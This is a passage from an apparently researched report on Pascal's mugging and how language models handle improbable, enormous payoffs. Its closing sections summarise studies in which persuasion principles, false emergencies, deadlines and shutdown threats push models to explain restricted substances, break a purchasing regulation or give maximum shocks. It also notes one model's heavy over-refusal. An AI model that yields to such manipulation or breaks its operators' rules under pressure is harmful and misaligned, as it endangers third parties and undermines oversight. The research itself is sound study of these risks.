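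There is one hint about how value grows with quantity. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives or the amount of wellbeing in an outcome, a logarithmic curve often fitted the results well:

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where a and b are constants that depend on what the model is counting. On this curve, each tenfold increase in N adds the same amount of utility. The curve has no ceiling, but it rises so slowly that it would protect an agent from some muggers.

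Suppose Pascal's utility is a times the natural logarithm of his happy days. Bostrom's mugger promised 10^18 happy days, and the logarithm of that number is about 41, so at odds of one in 10^16 the promise adds less than a × 10^-14 to expected utility. If Pascal expects another 10,000 happy days, giving up one of them lowers his utility by about a/10,000. That loss is far larger than the expected gain, so he should keep his wallet. Yudkowsky's mugger would still succeed, because taking the logarithm of a tower of threes removes roughly one layer, and 3^^^^3 has so many layers that losing one makes no difference.

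The curve describes choices over modest quantities, and many functions that look logarithmic up to a few thousand lives could level off soon afterwards, so it does not predict that GPT-4o would pay the mugger. However, a designer would most like to know whether the model's utilities are bounded, and the study gives no evidence that they are.

### Rewording the question

The paper's most widely reported findings were exchange rates between lives. The fitted curves implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. A critic on LessWrong reran parts of the experiment with the published code and found that these exchange rates depended heavily on the wording.

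The original question asked the model to compare two pieces of good news, for example that some Americans had been saved from a terminal illness or that some Japanese people had. It didn't state that the people in the other option would die. The critic added this to each option and got very different rates from GPT-4o:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | With deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
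| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The critic argued that the models were judging which news would be more welcome, and that such judgments can look much worse than they are. News that an American has been saved from malaria is less welcome than the same news about a Nigerian, because it also implies that someone caught malaria in the United States. A person could therefore prefer the news about the Nigerian without caring less about Americans.

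Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implied, so a different wording described different states and could reasonably produce different utilities. He also reported that the exchange rates came much closer to one when the models reasoned before answering, and agreed that a model doesn't have a single utility function. In his view, how good a model judges an outcome to be depends on how much computation it can use to consider it.

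This concession matters because an expected-utility maximizer needs definite magnitudes to multiply by its probabilities. If rewording a question changes a ratio by a factor of four, its wording partly creates the utilities it is supposed to measure. A mugger wouldn't need precise utilities, though, because a fourfold error makes no difference when one side of the calculation is 3^^^^3. The mugging depends on whether the value of lives keeps growing at such numbers under any wording.

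The two also disagreed about whether the museum question involved a real decision. The critic pointed out that no painting was in danger and that a model could tell this. Mazeika answered that what a language model says is effectively what it does. This is true of a chatbot, but an agent that can move money or edit files may treat a real decision differently from a questionnaire.

### Preferences outside the questionnaire

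If a model's utilities guide its behavior, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

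The models didn't produce better work when the higher-ranked outcome was at stake. Other models, which judged the texts without knowing the stakes, preferred those written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Telling the models how important it was to perform well did improve the results in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were capable of better work.

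The models may have already been doing their best in both conditions until someone explicitly asked for more. But their work got worse when success was tied to a harmful outcome, so they were sensitive to some consequences, though not to the differences in utility that Zhou and Ackerman had measured. A model could rank saving more lives highly in a questionnaire, and the promise of that outcome could still have no effect on what it does next.

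*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) looked for preferences that models have about their own circumstances. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the penalty or free time from 0 to 10, asked each question 50 times, and looked for models that gave up points as the intensity increased.

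Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, five met the study's standard for coherent trade-offs, 17 showed weaker trade-offs, and 26 showed none. In the deletion game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing 3 until the risk of deletion reached 50%, while Claude Opus 4.1 stopped as soon as there was any risk.

If these two models were maximizing expected points minus a fixed penalty for deletion, we could infer the penalty from their choices. Choosing 3 instead of 2 gains one point. Sonnet accepted this at a 40% risk of deletion but not at 50%, so its penalty would be between 2 and 2.5 points. Opus refused at a 10% risk, so its penalty would be more than 10 points. It seems unlikely that either number measures something the model cares about in general. Sonnet's switch at even odds looks more like the result of a rule of thumb about which risks are acceptable.

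The count of five probably understates how coherent the models were. A model that always chooses 3 shows no trade-off, but an agent that didn't mind oversight at all would make the same choices. Models that did respond counted as coherent only if their choices shifted in the same direction, or stayed the same, at every step from 0 to 10. With 50 answers per step, a small random fluctuation could break that pattern. GPT-4o's responses to restrictions on its capabilities varied by 90 percentage points and still counted as weak. The study is still evidence against a single scale that covers everything a model might care about, since the same model could react sharply to deletion and ignore the other penalties.

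### Scenarios and equations

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five models for a human bias. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people take more risks when they see themselves as losing than when they see themselves as winning. In one scenario, a coach chooses between a guaranteed half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two, which all have an expected value of half a point. The models chose the riskiest plan 0.8% of the time when the game was tied and 85.6% of the time when the team was 15 points behind.

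Other scenarios produced smaller effects or the opposite one. The models were more cautious about changing careers when the story emphasized losses. The models' own calculations also didn't determine their choices. In one military scenario, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 calculated that all three options had the same expected value and chose a moderate risk. When the story emphasized gains, it did the same calculation but chose the safe option.

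When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, these effects disappeared. The two models tested this way, GPT-4o and o3, always answered that the options were equally good. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios and that the models reason perfectly without that language.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The models could answer that they were indifferent in the mathematical version, but had to choose an option in the stories. The mathematical version also defined value as proportional to points, which made indifference the correct answer. And some of the choices in the stories are sensible. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left wants to win the game, and a guaranteed half point wouldn't help. Since every option had the same expected value, these answers can't show whether a model would choose an option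 with lower expected value because of how the story was told.

Gambles with unequal values provide a more direct test. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models took a gamble instead of a sure option, on gambles at even odds:

| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Both worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
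| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest of these models, took more than half of the gambles it should have refused. The GPT-5 models almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, and usually took the safe option when the two were equal. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts to accept or decline, and fitted a utility function to each model's decisions. Every function rose with wealth, as a rational agent's would, and the models became less cautious once they were losing money, much as prospect theory predicts.

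Recent models can therefore follow expected value closely when a question gives them small sums and clear odds. This suggests that step-by-step reasoning is more likely than a hidden utility function to lead a model into Yudkowsky's problem. Whether a model calculates the expected value of a mugger's offer may depend on whether it treats the offer as an arithmetic problem or as a conversation with a stranger. None of these studies tested a gamble like the St. Petersburg game, where most of the expected value comes from tiny chances of huge payoffs.

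### Training models to follow the formula

In October 2026, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained models to maximize expected utility on purpose. They wanted small models that hospitals or banks could run on their own computers to make consistent decisions. In one example, a university decides whether to offer a student academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability that the student drops out, offering support has the lower expected cost when

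p ≥ 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%.

The researchers took 200 cases from 20 datasets and asked each of six models for a probability before mentioning any costs. They then added the costs, described the decision in eight different ways, and asked for a probability and an action together. Two kinds of mistake were common. Without training or time to reason, the models contradicted the probability they had just stated in between a quarter and a half of their actions. They also changed their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond random variation, after learning the costs.

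Yamin and colleagues trained the models to keep their original probability and take the action the formula recommended. After training, the best three models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when they reasoned step by step about familiar kinds of decision. The training carried over well to new subjects, such as a different area of medicine or finance, but less well to unfamiliar ways of describing the costs.

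The same formula tells an agent to pay the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal loses one happy day if he pays a liar, and misses 10^18 happy days if he refuses an honest man. The formula recommends paying when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + 10^18), or about 10^-18.

Pascal assigned a probability of 10^-16, so a coherent decision-maker hands over the wallet. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, any nonzero probability that a model could write down would be high enough to lead to the same decision.

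Training a model to hold its beliefs steady could also remove a useful defense against muggers. In the academic support case, how bad a mistake would be is not evidence of whether the student will drop out, so a model that changes its probability when the stakes change has made an error. But a mugger's promises become less credible as they get larger, as Bostrom's Pascal noticed. A model that learned never to revise a probability when the stakes change would not become more skeptical as the mugger promised more.

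The training may not have this effect in practice. The costs in the experiment differed by at most 10 to 1, and the thresholds ran from 9% to 91%, so it included no case where a tiny probability should determine the choice. Models that answer without reasoning also tend to give round probabilities. A model that rounds to the nearest percent would give the mugger's claim a probability of zero and refuse, as if it had a probability threshold of half a percent. If it gave 1% instead, it would pay whenever the mugger promised more than about 100 times what he asked for.

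Yamin and colleagues also trained models to decline to decide when a prompt leaves out one of the costs. This would not stop a mugger, who would state both. Their system accepts the utilities in a prompt, which is appropriate when a hospital has set them but dangerous when a stranger has. Pascal's mugging becomes a more relevant concern if developers train models to follow the expected utility formula without also teaching them whose numbers to use.

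### Whether capable agents converge on expected utility

Some researchers expect capable agents to become expected-utility maximizers even if nobody trains them to. Tarsney traces one version of the argument for this to Yudkowsky. The argument starts from the four axioms of expected utility theory, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses to test reasoning models. An agent must be able to compare any two gambles, its preferences must not form cycles, no outcome may be infinitely better than another, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not reverse a preference between them. An agent that satisfies all four behaves as though it maximized the expected value of some utility function.

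The next step in the argument is that an agent that violates the axioms can fall into a money pump, a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Training and competition penalize guaranteed losses. If they continue long enough, they should remove the violations and leave an agent that acts like an expected-utility maximizer.

Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximization but calls it a substantive assumption and says he is skeptical of this defense. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument in detail and concludes that it fails.

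An agent can, however, avoid sure losses without satisfying the axioms. Suppose that an agent can't compare a holiday with a painting, and still can't when someone adds a dollar to the holiday. It might swap the holiday and the dollar for the painting, then the painting for the holiday alone, and end up a dollar poorer. It can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. It still has no complete ranking of outcomes, so no utility function describes its preferences.

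An agent can also be extremely capable without having preferences about the whole world. A chess program searches extensively for the best legal move, but its search doesn't include ways to distract its opponent. A LessWrong post, *Is strong coherence anti natural*, suggests that systems that learn from experience tend to acquire many separate values, each strongest in situations like those in which training rewarded it. This fits the finding that changing the wording or scenario can change a model's apparent preferences. Models could still become more consistent as training improves, as they did in the study by Mazeika and colleagues.

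Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't lead to the agent in Yudkowsky's story. The axioms don't require the value of lives to grow in proportion to their number. McGee's bets guarantee a loss for an agent with unbounded utility, so pressure to avoid sure losses should favor a bounded utility function. Tarsney's own model has only finitely many outcomes, which makes utility bounded.

Training on actual results would also discourage paying. Suppose an agent meets muggers in a billion training episodes, and each mugger has an independent one in 10^16 chance of keeping his word. Even if the agent always pays, the chance that it ever receives a reward is about one in 10 million. Each time it pays and gets no reward, it loses five dollars, so the training algorithm makes paying less likely, however much the muggers promised. An agent that learns from experience this way ends up ignoring probabilities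 too small to show up in its training. It could still pay if it learned to calculate expected utilities from the probabilities and payoffs in a prompt, because the calculation gives weight to a reward the agent has never seen anyone receive.

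## What language models do with improbable, enormous payoffs

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of Pascal's mugging on language models. The closest substitute is the St. Petersburg game. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the game, then changed its rules to see whether their bids still made sense.

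### Bids for a game of infinite value

In this version, a player pays an entry fee and tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the prize is 2^n dollars. Each possible prize adds a dollar to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, and an agent that values money in proportion to its amount should pay any fee. But half of all games pay $2, and 15 out of 16 pay $16 or less. People in experiments usually offer well under $25.

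Huang and colleagues described the rules and asked each model for the most it would pay, as a single dollar amount. They asked 10 times at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most likely token every time, and 30 times at 0.7, which adds some randomness. They took each model's median answer. For most models they switched off the reasoning mode, in which a model reasons at length in writing before it answers.

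At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models made finite bids, and the median was $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 models did, and the median was $20.

All the models could work out that the game's expected value is infinite, because Huang and colleagues had excluded any that couldn't. In a separate version, the researchers asked each model for the expected value before asking for a bid, and 23 models still made finite bids, again with medians of $10 and $20.

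The prompt may partly explain the low bids. It gave 10, 20 and 100 as example answers, and two of those numbers are the median bids. It also required a specific number, which makes "infinity" an awkward reply.

### The same game, cut short

In one variant the game ends after 20 tosses, and a player who has thrown 20 tails gets 2^20 dollars, or $1,048,576. Each of the 20 tosses on which heads could first appear adds a dollar to the expected winnings, and the run of 20 tails adds one more, for a total of $21. Nearly all the models bid exactly that. Huang and colleagues classed 26 of them as tracking the mathematical limit at a temperature of 0.7, and 25 at 0. (The class also includes any infinite bids.)

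The short game never pays more than the original, and it pays less whenever the first 20 tosses are all tails. Nobody who prefers more money to less should offer more for the short game than for the original. But the median bid for the original game at 0.7 was $10, so at least 11 of the models must have offered more for the short game.

A bounded utility function can't explain those bids. If it made the original game worth only $10, it would make the short game worth no more than $10. The same is true of a logarithmic utility function, or of a probability threshold high enough to reduce the original game's value to $10.

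A better explanation is that the models learned their answer from training data. The St. Petersburg game is a famous paradox, and discussions of it usually mention that sensible people pay only a few dollars. The 20-toss version looks like an exercise with a correct solution. Huang and colleagues also list learned conventions about reasonable answers as a possible cause, though their experiment can't trace any bid to the training data. If this is the cause, a model might refuse Yudkowsky's mugger because its training data discusses him, but still pay a stranger with a new story.

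### Models with a budget

In another variant, the model has $10,000 and can play 100 games at the same fee, so it can afford at most $100 a game. Fifteen models bid exactly $100 at a temperature of 0, and 13 did at 0.7. A player who pays that much spends the whole $10,000 and has less than a 2% chance of winning it back. Some of these models may simply have divided 10,000 by 100 or picked the last of the example answers.

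Huang and colleagues also offered each model a single game, both when it had $100 and when it had $10,000. At both temperatures, 13 models bid all or nearly all their money, or an infinite sum. Someone who pays $10,000 for one game recovers it only if the first 13 tosses are all tails, a 1 in 8,192 chance. Five models bid more when they had more money but kept well below the total, as people tend to. The other 10 changed their bids little or not at all.

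For comparison, Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century solution to the paradox treats utility as the logarithm of wealth. On that view, the game is worth about $7.80 to someone with $100 and $14.20 to someone with $10,000.

These worrying results should count for more than the reassuring bids in the original game. Without a budget, no finite number stands for "everything", and a model falls back on a modest bid. When given a definite sum to spend, nearly half of the models would stake all of it on a prize they will almost certainly not win.

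When Huang and colleagues asked models to calculate the expected value first, the number that went to the limit in the wealth test rose from 13 to 18 at a temperature of 0 and 19 at 0.7. In the repeated game, it rose to 22 at both temperatures. This is some evidence that a model would be easier to mug if it worked out the expected value before answering. The evidence is indirect because the models only had to state one quantity and nobody was trying to deceive them.

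### Asking for a human answer

Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" had a modest effect on the models' bids. At a temperature of 0, Huang and colleagues compared 112 sets of bids with and without the phrase, one set for each model in each of four variants. (The fourth gave the model a low-, middle- or high-income job.) The number of human-like sets rose from 13 to 27, and the number at a mathematical limit fell from 53 to 40, but most sets stayed in the same class. In the 20-toss game, 26 of the 28 models didn't lower their bids, and in the original game the phrase raised seven bids and lowered four.

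Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had a clearer effect on the size of the bids. Huang and colleagues compared three Qwen models from Alibaba before and after this training. At a temperature of 0, tuning lowered 25 of 48 bids and raised five. Sets of bids at a mathematical limit fell from 17 to 8 out of 42, but human-like sets rose only from 2 to 5, and at a temperature of 0.7 human-like sets fell from 3 to 1. The training seems to have made these models less likely to name extreme sums without giving them a consistent way to value a gamble. Three fairly small models from one company are weak evidence about language models in general. The standard for "human-like" is also loose, because it is based on earlier experiments and nobody gave the same prompts to people.

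The study also differs from a mugging because the models knew the exact odds and had no reason to doubt that the game would pay, whereas a mugger's victim has to decide how far to believe him. And a low bid is weak evidence of how the bidder values lives. Someone may offer only $10 because a billionth dollar is useless to them, and still think the billionth life matters as much as the first.

### Larger sums at even odds

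Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, kept the odds ordinary and varied the stakes. Each model chose between a sure sum and a coin toss that paid either half or one and a half times a set average. The average ranged from $10 to $10 million. By trying 41 sure sums for each toss, the researchers found how much of the average a model would give up for certainty:

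| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | less than 4% either way | less than 4% either way |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

At the largest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would take a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

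These figures allow a rough check of whether a model's utility is bounded. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its winnings gives up 13.4% at every scale, because the square root of 0.5 × 1.5 is about 0.866. An agent that kept giving up some fixed share above 13.4%, however large the stakes became, would have a bounded utility function, and one that kept giving up a fixed share below 13.4% would have an unbounded one. Sonnet's 24% is above that threshold and GPT-5.6's 8% is below it. But the shares were still changing as the stakes rose, and $10 million is far smaller than a payoff of 3^^^^3, so neither figure establishes whether the model's utility is bounded, even for money.

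The four frontier models became more cautious as the payoffs grew, even though the money was hypothetical. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that people become more cautious when experimenters scale up real payoffs, but not hypothetical ones. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up human habits from their training text, or that later training may have made them careful whenever a lot seems to be at stake.

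Models respond less consistently to larger stakes in experiments on sharing money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, raised the sum from $10 to $10,000. Four of their six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed, and Gemma 3's rose by about six percentage points with each tenfold increase. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models on sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered the share it offered as the sum grew. Even at these stakes, the direction of the effect varies between models, so nobody can extrapolate from such games to the enormous payoffs a mugger promises.

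Mikaelson and colleagues also found that in six of the seven model families they compared, the newer model departed less often from the option with the higher expected value. Two other models classified the written explanations. Most of the older models had also worked out the expected value, but some chose against it because of the story. Among GPT answers that followed expected value, the share that did not engage with the story rose from 35% for the older model to 93% for the newer one.

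A language model can safely ignore the story around a lottery and multiply the probability by the payoff. If it does the same in a Pascal's mugging, it discards its best reason to refuse, because nearly all the grounds for suspicion are in the story, in which a stranger demands money and claims powers that nobody can check.

Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It often noticed that a gamble had the higher expected value but declined it because of legal duties or harm to third parties. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused one question about an AI's autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The difference came from the order of the options, so such a refusal doesn't show that the model recognized a mugging.

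### Picking the number of lives

An informal test that users shared in December 2025 comes closer to the mugging, because the model has only the user's word for what is at stake. The user asks a model to pick a number, says that its choice has just saved that many lives, and asks for another number. The obvious choice for a model that takes the claim seriously is 100, the highest number allowed. GPT-5.2 picked a negative number, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't pick 100 either. When the tester asked Opus 4.5 what an AI should do, it answered that the AI should pick a number as if nobody had mentioned lives, because an AI that switched to 100 would be easier to exploit.

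This can be read as sound resistance to manipulation. An assistant that changes its behavior whenever someone says lives are at stake shows users how to control it, and they may next ask for something more harmful than a number. Anyone who really let people live or die by a chatbot's guess would also be malicious, and might be lying about which numbers save them. On this view, the model should ignore the claim, or stop playing and ask what is going on.

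The other reading is that the models failed to take a harmless precaution. Yudkowsky's victim loses five dollars by paying, but a model loses nothing by saying 100 instead of 42. Even an agent with a bounded utility function should therefore choose 100, as long as it thinks the user's claim is slightly more likely to be true than the opposite claim, that 42 leads to the better outcome. An agent with a probability threshold would at worst be indifferent. The worry about exploitation is a reason to refuse later requests that involve a real loss, and a model could say 100 now and still refuse those.

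The second reading seems stronger for this one choice, but the first seems stronger for a general policy, since a model that talks to millions of people can't treat each conversation as the only one. Neither reading gives a reason to choose a negative number, except as the result of a random pick. The test is only an anecdote from a handful of conversations, with no count of how often each model gave each answer and no comparison with what the models pick when lives aren't mentioned. Opus 4.5's explanation is a general opinion about the scenario and may have had nothing to do with the number the model chose.

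### A test of the mugging itself

Opper, an AI vendor, polled a panel of six models on its website about Pascal's wager, a relative of Pascal's mugging. Five rejected the wager in the first poll, and all six did in the second. They relied on standard objections, chiefly the one about rival gods. Their votes were not independent, because the models could read one another's answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its vote after doing so.

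*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, used a better method on other puzzles, including Newcomb's problem, in which a player chooses whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has decided what to put in them. The test changed the numbers to see whether the models would stick to their answers. Nobody seems to have done this for Pascal's mugging.

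Ordinary lottery experiments use odds far shorter than those in Pascal's mugging. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) offers models a choice between a sure $5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000. The odds in Bostrom's dialogue are 10 trillion times longer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) makes the right comparison, between reasoning models and conversational ones, but its payoffs only reach the thousands. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and say researchers still need to study very improbable, extreme payoffs.

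An experiment that settled the question would independently vary the probability, the payoff, what the model gives up by accepting, and how familiar the wording is. Probabilities could run from one in 100 to one in 10^16, and payoffs from a thousand lives to 10^18 and then to 3^^^^3. Some trials should let the model accept without giving up anything. The wording could be Yudkowsky's original, the same offer in an unpublished story, a lottery with no story, or a routine decision inside a longer task.

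The main ways of handling such offers would then produce different patterns:

| What drives the choice | Payoff rises, probability fixed | Probability falls, payoff rises to match | Cost is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility proportional to lives | Accepts once the payoff is large enough | Makes the same choice throughout | Accepts |
| Bounded utility | Stops responding near the ceiling | Eventually refuses | Accepts |
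| Probability threshold | Never pays if the probability is below the threshold | Refuses below the threshold | Indifferent below the threshold |
| Learned answer | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

Varying the cost would also show the most a model will pay for a small chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives and the most it will pay for a small chance of saving a million. Comparing the two amounts would show how much more it values the larger number of lives.

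Six probabilities, six payoffs, four costs and four wordings make 576 combinations. Thirty trials of each would take 17,280 calls to a model, slightly fewer than the 17,750 that Mikaelson and colleagues made to Claude Opus 5. The researchers would need to run everything twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Several frontier models don't let users turn reasoning off, so this comparison would need models that do. The prompt shouldn't contain sample answers, and the demands should be harmless, since a model may refuse a harmful one for reasons unrelated to the odds.

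A real mugger doesn't state the probability that he will keep his promise, so in a second set of trials the model would have to estimate it. Some models would give their probability before they heard the payoff, like Bostrom's Pascal, and others afterwards. If the second group's probabilities fell as the payoff rose, the researchers could measure whether they fell fast enough to keep the expected payoff from growing. They could also compare how a model responds to a stranger's promise and to a technical report that describes the same effect. A model that refused the stranger but acted on the report would be distrusting the speaker, and could still be vulnerable to improbable hypotheses from other sources.

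## Claims of enormous stakes as a way to manipulate assistants and agents

A user can put pressure on a language model with far smaller stakes than the 3^^^^3 lives in Pascal's mugging. It may be enough to claim that a patient will die, or that a company will collapse tonight, unless the model provides something it normally withholds. The model usually can't check such a claim. Researchers have measured how models respond to urgency, threats, guilt and other ordinary kinds of pressure, and some of the effects are large.

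### From a claim to a decision

A claim of high stakes can change a model's answer without any expected-utility calculation. Models learn from text in which people usually try to help in an emergency, so describing an emergency makes a helpful reply more likely. Later training can strengthen this tendency if graders prefer answers that respond warmly to a user's distress. If a model reasons before answering, its reasoning can also lead it to comply, for example by concluding that a privacy rule exists to protect people and so shouldn't stop it from saving someone.

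*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) finds that social framing alone can shift models' moral judgments, including in harmful directions. But a model may change its judgment without changing how it acts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which asked models whether they agreed with proposals about moral dilemmas, cautions that unstable opinions don't show that a model will disobey instructions.

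Some models seem to weigh expected costs. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. When the prompt said that the regulation required a certified supplier and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model obeyed 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it again obeyed every time. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, which was more than the expected cost of an unlikely fine of the same amount. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always obeyed, even when the prompt mentioned the small fine.

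A false emergency resembles a mugging in that the speaker chooses what stakes to claim, gives up nothing by claiming them, and attaches a demand. The main difference is that the claim is far more probable. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance to a claim that ten people will die unless it discloses a file. The expected loss from refusing is then 0.2 lives, which is serious by ordinary standards. Even Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 wouldn't exclude the claim, and ten lives are far below any ceiling a designer would put on a utility function. An agent whose design solves Pascal's mugging could therefore still give in to a false emergency.

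### Pressure and compliance

The largest experiments on persuading language models come from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the co-authors, had described in people. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of plain requests and 72.0% of requests that used one of the principles. Telling the model that only a minute remained raised compliance with the insult request from 13% to 85%.

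In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the group then repeated the test on three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model how to make six regulated substances, and paired every persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Overall compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

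| Principle | What the prompt appealed to | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request that the model had already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as a family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people commonly do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A system about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
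| Reciprocity | A favor to the model | 24% | 31% |

Some effects were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes one substance for which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when a sister asked. The models sometimes noticed the technique in their written reasoning, and the overall effect was smaller than in 2025. But both the requests and the models had changed, so the two studies don't show how much reasoning helped.

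The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused to explain and sometimes explained, so the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests. It doesn't measure how often persuasion would work on requests that models always refuse. No one in these conversations claimed that lives were at stake. The time limit comes closest to an emergency, and it raised compliance by only nine points in the newer models.

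Urgency had a much stronger effect on the purchasing assistants. Okamoto and colleagues tried nine kinds of pressure from an employee, and a pressing deadline worked best, even though the emergency was a shortage of toner. In one setting, the prompt described the regulation and its weak enforcement but did not command obedience. With a deadline, all twelve models obeyed the regulation at most 9% of the time in that setting. A few had rarely obeyed it even without a deadline (Grok 4.1 Fast did so 8% of the time), but Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 68% to zero, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from at least 84% to 9%. An employee who openly overruled the regulation had less success, and GPT-OSS-120B still obeyed it 67% of the time. With only 25 trials per setting, each figure could be off by about 10 points either way, which is far too little to explain the largest drops.

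A claim can also put the model's own existence at stake. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, adapted Stanley Milgram's study, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks. Eleven open models played the volunteer, with twelve shock buttons. When a model refused, a scripted experimenter insisted up to five times, and in half of the conditions the last of these messages was a threat to shut the model down. Over 2,640 runs, most models reached or came close to the strongest shock, often while expressing distress, and they did so even in the conditions without the threat. Milgram's study is so well known that some models may have been continuing a familiar story.

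### Threats, tips and the quality of answers

Many users have raised the stakes to try to get better answers, rather than forbidden ones. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested a social media post's advice to offer a tip, using tips of $1 to $1,000 on ChatGPT and several Llama 2 models. Later experiments suggest that such offers make little difference to accuracy. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models the same tasks with and without the promise of money, and average accuracy stayed between 68.1% and 68.6% in every condition. In 2025, the Wharton group tested threats and tips on difficult multiple-choice questions, and neither generally changed the scores.

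Emotional language also had little effect. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), adding emotional phrases to prompts changed accuracy by less than 2% in every category. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tested one small model with prompts that offered praise for either caution or confidence. At a high reasoning setting, the model solved 19 of 24 problems with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one, and at a medium setting it did equally well with both. Its style changed more clearly, with more hedging in response to the cautious prompt.

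These results are consistent with the ones on compliance. Solving a mathematics problem depends on whether the model can work out the answer, and a threat gives it no new information. In the persuasion experiments, the models already had the information, and the prompt affected whether they shared it. A company that tested only its model's accuracy under pressure could therefore miss the effect of such prompts on compliance.

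### Agents with email and files

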